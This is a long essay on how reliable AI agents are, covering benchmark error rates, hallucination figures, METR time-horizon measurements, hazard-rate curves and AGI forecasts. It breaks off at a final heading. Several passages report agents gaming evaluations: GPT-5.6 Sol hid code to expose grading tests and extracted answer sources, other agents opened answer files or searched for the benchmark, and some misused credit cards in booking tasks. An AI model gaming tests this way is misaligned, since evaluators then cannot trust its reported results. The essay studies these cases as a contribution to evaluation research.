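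Newer agents have become better calibrated, but they haven't become consistently better at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence figures when they are right than when they are wrong. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated because her forecasts match the average. But they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today, because she gives the same figure on wet days and dry ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, while random confidence figures would score about 0.5.

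Even calibration has improved unevenly. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed modest improvement. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could noticeably raise their accuracy on that benchmark by withholding the answers they were least sure of, and their gains were modest.

Rule-breaking has become rarer, and in customer service the most common violation is now a wrong charge or refund. The remaining violations may not have become milder, since accurate agents don't reliably score better for severity than weak ones. According to arachnemag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary on the study, GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. The study can also label serious errors as only "medium". GPT-4o rated errors out of 10, with 6 to 8 for problems such as exposing personal data, and the researchers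 classed ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as "medium".

Rabanser and colleagues think that calibration and safety may have improved because companies deliberately trained for them, though they can't confirm this from outside. If they are right, consistency may have failed to improve only because nobody has tried very hard yet. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

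Other tests broadly support the finding that more capable models are not necessarily more reliable. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks, with three repeats under each of two set-ups, and completed 23,392 runs. The models' ranking by capability differed substantially from their ranking by reliability. The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent starts using its tools in no sensible order. These occurred in up to 19% of runs. Adding a memory of earlier steps did not improve any of the ten models on long tasks.

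Khanal and colleagues also cite an older result, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's shopping tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of completing every task on each attempt, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61⁸) on all eight. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. So even this rather unreliable model was more predictable than its average suggested, at least to someone who knew which tasks it could usually do.

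A more recent test supports the same conclusion. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* gives results for 18 models on routine office tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 52% of the tasks on all five runs. Even on the most generous scoring, the best result was about 60%, which suggests that most of GPT-5.5's failures were on tasks it could not do at all. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding faults that more testing might fix.

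### How often models state falsehoods

AI agents act on what language models write, and these models sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Published hallucination rates for leading models run from about 2% to over 90%. The rates can vary this much because researchers ask different questions and divide the number of hallucinations by different totals.

Some of the lowest error rates come from programming. Programmers build software partly from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (May 2026) measures how often five models named packages that don't exist. Across almost 40,000 responses per model, the share of invented names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, the best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, and commercial models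 averaged 5.2%. All five newer models did better than that average, but none matched the best 2024 model. Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models, so the comparison probably understates what the largest models of 2026 could do.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented package names of the five models, but the lowest share of responses containing one, at 2.15%. This is mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests, and a refusal contains no invented packages. A programmer who wants an answer might reasonably choose a different model from one who is worried about bad code.

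*HalluScore* (2026), also from May, reports much higher rates. It tests models on Arabic questions chosen because they tend to produce made-up answers. Two Arabic-language models and OpenAI's o3 gave false answers more than 80% of the time, and every model made some errors on questions that contained a false assumption. Because these are trick questions, the results don't show how often o3 is wrong on everyday ones. They do show that users can get a false answer by asking a misleading question, even by accident.

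*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI policy, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for hallucination rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models. Such figures mean little without a denominator. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 10. Its wrong answers make up 30% of all the questions, 33% of those it attempted, and 75% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. The last figure shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" when it doesn't produce a correct one. All three are legitimate measures, and any of them could appear in a headline as the hallucination rate.

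The same paper reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% between test conditions, and that DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. It concludes that organisations should design their checks assuming that any answer might be confidently wrong. Both models are older, and falls this large make it hard to predict a model's error rate in practice from its score under one set of test conditions.

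### Why measured error rates mislead

Errors in benchmarks can make AI look worse than it is. Cuadron and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench and found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. When they compared the two sets, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. Calibration was also better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, which is evidence that faulty tests aren't the only cause of poor consistency.

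Failures can also come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On GAIA, the Princeton agents failed every task that involved a spreadsheet file because the scaffold lacked a necessary component. A larger correction affected CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, especially after a few grading errors were fixed by hand. The researchers then declared the benchmark solved. The earlier failure rate therefore did not show the limit of what the model could do.

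Tests can also make AI look better than it is. In the Princeton team's own GAIA set-up, agents could open a folder that contained the answers. Other agents found copies of the answer file online. The earlier *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The project discovered this only by examining the agents' logs with the help of a language model. The same method revealed misuse of credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which a test that scored only the final booking could have missed.

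Automated grading can also hide differences between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares human ratings of how faithful models' answers were with automatic measures of similarity. Human raters saw substantial differences between models, but these differences were up to 28 times smaller on the automatic measures. A firm that relied on those measures might conclude that the leading models are about equally accurate.

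Controlled tests also leave out much of the disorder of real work. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions and broke tools, but they didn't test what happens when someone tries to trick the agent, and they used only one scaffold per benchmark. Where they could, they set the models' randomness to zero. Agents may need some randomness to do their best work, so the figures may overstate how consistent such agents are in practice. Benchmarks also tend to use fairly short tasks. Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that this hides how failures build up over many steps, though his evidence comes from artificial tasks and mostly older models.

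Small tests are particularly bad at detecting rare disasters. If an agent completes 130 runs without a catastrophic error, its true rate of such errors could still be about 2.3% per run, because an agent with that rate has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of 130 clean runs. The uncertainty is larger if the 130 runs consist of 26 tasks repeated five times, since we learn less from repeating a task than from trying a new one. By comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

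Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. People can ask an agent for almost anything, its software and data keep changing, and it isn't always clear what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by unsafe means.

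Incidents from real use show what can go wrong, but rarely how often it does. Air Canada's chatbot told a man travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The case establishes who is responsible for a chatbot's false answer in that province, but to calculate an error rate we would also need to know how many customers got correct answers and how many got wrong ones without noticing.

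Failure rates on the newest benchmarks don't show a trend either, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents master the old ones. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists pass rates of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both newer than any model in the Princeton study. The failure rate on the latest benchmark could stay above 60% for years even while agents improve enormously. The best evidence of change comes from running old and new models on the same tasks, as Rabanser and colleagues did.

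### Which failures matter for which uses

A given error rate matters much less when a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues use this to explain why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely despite their mistakes. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

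Inconsistency does the most harm where people have a right to equal treatment. If two passengers with identical tickets ask an airline's AI agent for a refund and only one gets it, the airline has treated the other unfairly, even if the agent is right nine times in ten. By contrast, someone asking an AI agent for birthday party ideas would want a different answer each time.

Poor discrimination matters most to organisations that want people to check only the doubtful cases. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 100 claims and gets 20 wrong, and the staff have time to review 50. If the agent is least confident about the claims it got wrong, staff who review the 50 least confident cases will see all 20 errors. If its confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, they will see about ten, and the other ten will go unchecked. Better calibration doesn't solve this, because the insurer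 learns that about 20 claims are wrong but not which ones. So the improvement in calibration helps managers decide whether to use an agent, but it does little to reduce checking.

Sensitivity to wording matters most for services open to the public, since customers don't know which phrases an agent handles well. The problem seems worse in open-ended work. Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent can take only a few actions, but the same kind of rewording on GAIA sometimes led an agent to run a completely different search.

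Invented package names are a small problem if the programmer notices that the download fails. But an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it. The download then works, and checking that the package exists won't reveal the problem.

Rare, severe errors matter wherever an agent can do something irreversible, such as deleting a database. A few hundred test runs without a failure can't rule them out. A company can still keep a backup that the agent can't access, and it can deny the agent permission to delete anything.

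## What do today's error rates imply about longer tasks and later models?

An error rate applies only to tasks roughly as long as the ones tested. An agent that fails one in twenty tasks that take a person an hour may fail most tasks that take a person a week, because longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong. The rate also changes when a better model replaces the old one. To predict these effects, researchers need a curve that relates success to task length and a trend that shows how the curve moves with new models. They know the trend fairly well at a 50% success rate, but they have almost no data at 99%, which is closer to what unsupervised work requires. Curves that fit the existing results about equally well give estimates of the task length an agent can handle at 99% that differ more than tenfold.

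### How METR builds a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes a person eight hours.

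The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated how long another 21 tasks would take. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to its success rates and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. For the models of 2024 alone, it doubled every 143 days. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, put the growth since the paper came out at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. Four months is therefore a fair round figure for the recent doubling time.

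A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people timed are also newcomers to the work, more like freelancers than permanent staff. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio held in general, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take someone who knows the project roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

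### Why agents can keep failing as horizons grow

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails, by definition, at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Suppose a software company always gives its agents jobs as long as the latest model's horizon, which grows over the years from one hour to twelve. About half of the jobs fail every year, so the managers might reasonably conclude that AI is as unreliable as ever. If the company had kept to one-hour jobs, the failure rate would have fallen from a half to roughly one in ten.

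The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So GPT-5, like GPT-4o, was more predictable than its average suggested.

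In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph with a threshold of only 50% success does not measure reliable performance. He wrote this in May 2026, when METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online, and he pointed out that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates. Even at 80%, they found horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%.

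The 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. As both horizons grow, agents become more reliable at tasks of any fixed length. METR expects the same trend at higher success rates, which is reasonable but hasn't been measured. Even if METR is right, we can't work out the current 99% horizon from the growth rate alone.

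### How firm the latest figures are

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The measurement is noisy because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and a test can't measure the limit of an agent that passes most of it.

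Alexander Barry examined the figure for METR (2026) in March. When he excluded the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. A model might have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thinks most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 happened to do very well. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. The human times are also noisy, and because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. All of these results fall inside the original interval, which mainly shows how wide it is. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, none of which exceeds 30 hours.

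The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) assessed in June, vary even more, because METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
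|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. Judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it doubts that Sol is far ahead of competing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

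The right treatment depends on the purpose of the estimate. A customer who wanted a working program would count one that merely passes the tests as a failure, but for someone worried about hacking, the same result shows that Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems around it. A single horizon cannot represent both facts, so anyone who cites "11 hours" or "270 hours" in an argument about oversight should say what they are using the number to measure.

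### A constant chance of failure

The simplest way to estimate the horizon for a higher success rate from a 50% horizon is to assume that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fits METR's original results roughly as well as METR's own curve, though he judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

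The risk of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is the hazard rate. When it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A task of length t contains t/T50 half-lives, so the chance of success is

2^(−t/T50)

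Setting this expression equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for a success rate p, t = T50 × log(1/p) ÷ log 2. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times T50, the 90% horizon about 0.15 times and the 99% horizon about 0.0145 times.

For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the horizons for 80%, 90% and 99% success are 3.9 hours, 1.8 hours and 10 minutes. To complete 99% of eight-hour tasks, an agent would need a T50 of 8 ÷ 0.0145, or about 550 hours, which is 46 times the present figure. Reaching that would take about 5.5 doublings, or 22 months if each doubling takes four months and 39 months if each takes seven. Every further "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten, so making up the difference takes another 3.3 doublings.

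On this model, the two grounds for oversight are closely connected, because we should expect a system that is already capable of very long projects to still make frequent mistakes at ordinary work. An agent that completed half of all month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) would still fail around one day-long task in thirty. An agent that people could trust with 99% of day-long tasks would also complete half of the tasks that take a person more than three months.

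Ord explains the constant risk by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where one failure anywhere ruins the whole. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. It therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task the agent can do, but a user who looked at single steps would hardly notice it. New models often seem only slightly better than old ones, and this is compatible with a horizon that doubles every few months.

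The chain leaves out agents' ability to repair their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches half of its errors in time does as well as one that errs on 0.5%. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts. In 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, it had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Part of the growth in horizons seems to come from better recovery rather than fewer errors.

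People also do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. METR's human testers had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which gives 0.4%, so the gap is much larger than he says. He suggests that this may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the pooled results mix skilled testers with weaker ones.

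### The same horizon on other curves

METR's own curve is the log-logistic, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β). With an illustrative β of 0.8, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about 2.3 minutes instead of 10 minutes. It would need a 50% horizon of about 2,500 hours to complete 99% of eight-hour tasks.

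Ord's rule, which assumes a constant hazard, worked tolerably for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which is evidence against that assumption. Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put Opus's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, while the rule predicts 93 minutes.

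Hamilton (2026) fitted a third curve, the Weibull, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change over time. With the same T50, it gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/T50)^k). When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard declines during the task. A new appliance has a declining hazard if it tends either to break in the first week or to last for years. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but k showed no clear trend.

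In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis. For a given 50% horizon, a declining hazard rate means more of the failures happen near the start, so agents do worse on short tasks than he had predicted and better on very long ones. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming the curve keeps its shape as models improve.

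| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | T50 needed for 99% on 8-hour tasks | Wait at a 4- or 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 550 hours | 22 or 39 months |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 2.1 hours | 2.3 minutes | 2,500 hours | 31 or 54 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 9,300 hours | 38 or 67 months |

By comparison, the 50% trend hardly depends on which curve is used. The reasonable methods Barry tried on Opus 4.6 changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, little more than half a doubling, while the T50 requirements in the table differ by a factor of 17, or about four doublings.

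The available results are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull with the log-logistic on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. He estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at the extremes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He reports that, on the real results, the Weibull gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. This gap is wider than the one in the table, which uses round values of k and β rather than fits to the same model.

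Even within one family of curves, the estimated steepness (β) varies with the model and the set of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's curve and got a β of about 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's older set of tasks and 0.8 on the newer one. For Opus 4.6, β was about 0.61, which would make the 99% horizon roughly 20 seconds.

The 20-second figure is not a reliable estimate, because agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, sometimes because the task itself is faulty, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

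The choice of curve also changes the forecast for very long tasks. For a task that takes a person three weeks, or 120 hours, which is ten times the horizon in the table, the constant-hazard model gives an agent a 0.1% chance of success, the Weibull 6% and the log-logistic 14%. So the curves that predict the lowest success rates on short tasks also predict the highest on very long ones. METR has no tasks of that length, so these figures are pure extrapolation. Still, someone who chooses one curve to show that agents are unreliable can't then use another to show that they are harmless without acknowledging the switch.

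### Whether agents become safer as they go

Zhao's November 2026 preprint shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has understood the job and will probably finish it. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a declining hazard needn't reflect how agents behave.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. Yet across all attempts, 29% fail in the first hour, 23% of the survivors fail in the second, and 18% of those left fail in the third. By the ninth hour, the failure rate is down to 9%. It falls because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy ones, and not because any task becomes safer. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves more generally that,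 whenever β is below 1, the same declining log-logistic curve can come from a hazard that falls, stays level or even rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task and the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task are both 54.5%. The two chances are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Two one-hour runs would be riskier than one two-hour run if the hazard fell as a task went on, because the agent would go through the riskier early part twice, and safer if the hazard rose.

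Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older set of results, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task only 23% longer. Zhao compared runs that METR had launched at different times, to guard against faults that affect a whole batch. In the newer set, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for three of five models. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, it did not do so for any of the ten strongest models.

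The test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with task length, and METR's records aren't enough to confirm either assumption. Even a sound result could also be explained by tasks getting harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The preprint has a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked it himself. The negative result seems secure because it follows from well-known mathematics, but the evidence for a rising hazard is much more tentative.

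Experiments that score each step avoid part of the problem. Zhao cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, as one of several studies that score errors step by step or vary the length of the same task. In Mittal's artificial tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last. His agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so some later steps may have been wrong only because an earlier one was, and the drop may not mean that new mistakes became more likely. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are also hard to accept. He reports a mean accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but multiplying 61% across eight steps gives about 2%.

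This dispute affects how to supervise an agent. If the risk of failure is highest at the start, a reviewer should check the agent's plan and first results. If the risk rises as the agent works, the reviewer's time is better spent near the end, or on stopping the agent and starting afresh. If most of the variation lies between tasks, when to check matters less than which tasks to hand over. Two findings favour this last possibility. In METR's results, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, against about 60% if the runs had been independent.

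### How soon agents might be reliable enough

Every waiting time in the table also depends on the doubling time, which may be changing. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to unreleased results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

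If horizons grew in step, a four-month doubling would become a two-month one, and the shortest wait in the table would fall from 22 months to 11. It is far from certain that they would. The estimate comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR warns may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

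In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems while real work is messy.

The two findings can both be true, since only one concerns well-defined tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents performed worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they found no sign that progress on those tasks was slower. Naam's evidence covers only a few months at one company, whose staff may have been giving its agents harder work as the models improved. Even so, an employer who wants to know when agents will be dependable should give Naam's evidence more weight than a benchmark, because it comes from the kind of work the employer has in mind.

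An organisation can also directly test whether an agent achieves the success rate it needs. To be 95% confident that the agent fails at fewer than 1% of eight-hour tasks, the organisation would have to see it complete about 300 different ones without a failure. Those tasks would take skilled people about 2,400 hours, almost as much as the 2,529 hours that METR's human testers spent on its entire original set of tasks.

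## Do present errors count against forecasts of powerful AI?

Today's errors count against a forecast of powerful AI only if we would expect fewer of them in a world where the forecast comes true. Whether we would depends on what the forecast predicts, and forecasts differ considerably.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100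 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

The 2050 date is conditional, so an expert who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). The experts were also forecasting what panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the survey for not separating beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about the panel's accuracy.

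The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. It wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the earlier date was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

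That threshold is largely guesswork. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their method has "huge weaknesses" and that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with this system would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast responded to METR's report of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, of which METR attributed perhaps 80% to AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below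 50%.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
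| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

These dates are for different events, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up everything that follows, while most of the panel expects nothing so dramatic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders warn about.

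Unreliability is fairly direct evidence against forecasts of AGI as the panel defines it, which must do most tasks well in every office job. It counts less against a forecast of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Evidence that AI often makes mistakes therefore supports part of that forecast.

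### Whether error is built in

Some sceptics argue that language models will never be dependable because error is built into how they work. They can cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which proves that there are possible sets of correct answers on which every language model goes wrong infinitely often. In the proof, a model is a computer program that turns each question into an answer, and a hallucination is any difference from the correct answer.

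The proof numbers all the models and all the questions, then invents the correct answers. It makes the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 therefore gets question 50 and every later question wrong.

We can learn little from the proof about error rates in practice, because the facts about court cases or software don't change to contradict whichever model is answering. Errors can also be infinite in number but extremely rare. A model that failed only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make six errors in the first million questions. The proof also covers every computer program, including any that could one day run a company or take over the internet. If some error is certain whether or not powerful AI is coming, then by Bayes' rule, seeing an error gives us no reason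 to change the forecast unless the amount or kind of error does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to predicting the amount of error. They consider a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and assume its confidence is well calibrated. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that the model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the model never saw, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can infer that there are many more to find.

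This minimum doesn't apply to a model that can decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. They think models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, and taking off three points for each mistake. A guess would then have an expected score of −0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3) for a model that is 60% sure and 0.6 points for one that is 90% sure.

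Such scoring helps only if a model can identify which of its answers are doubtful, and Rabanser and colleagues found no consistent improvement in that ability. A sceptic can reasonably expect invented facts to persist for some years. But such errors are a much smaller obstacle where an agent can check its work, such as by looking up a birthday or running the code it wrote.

### Whether the last failures are the hardest

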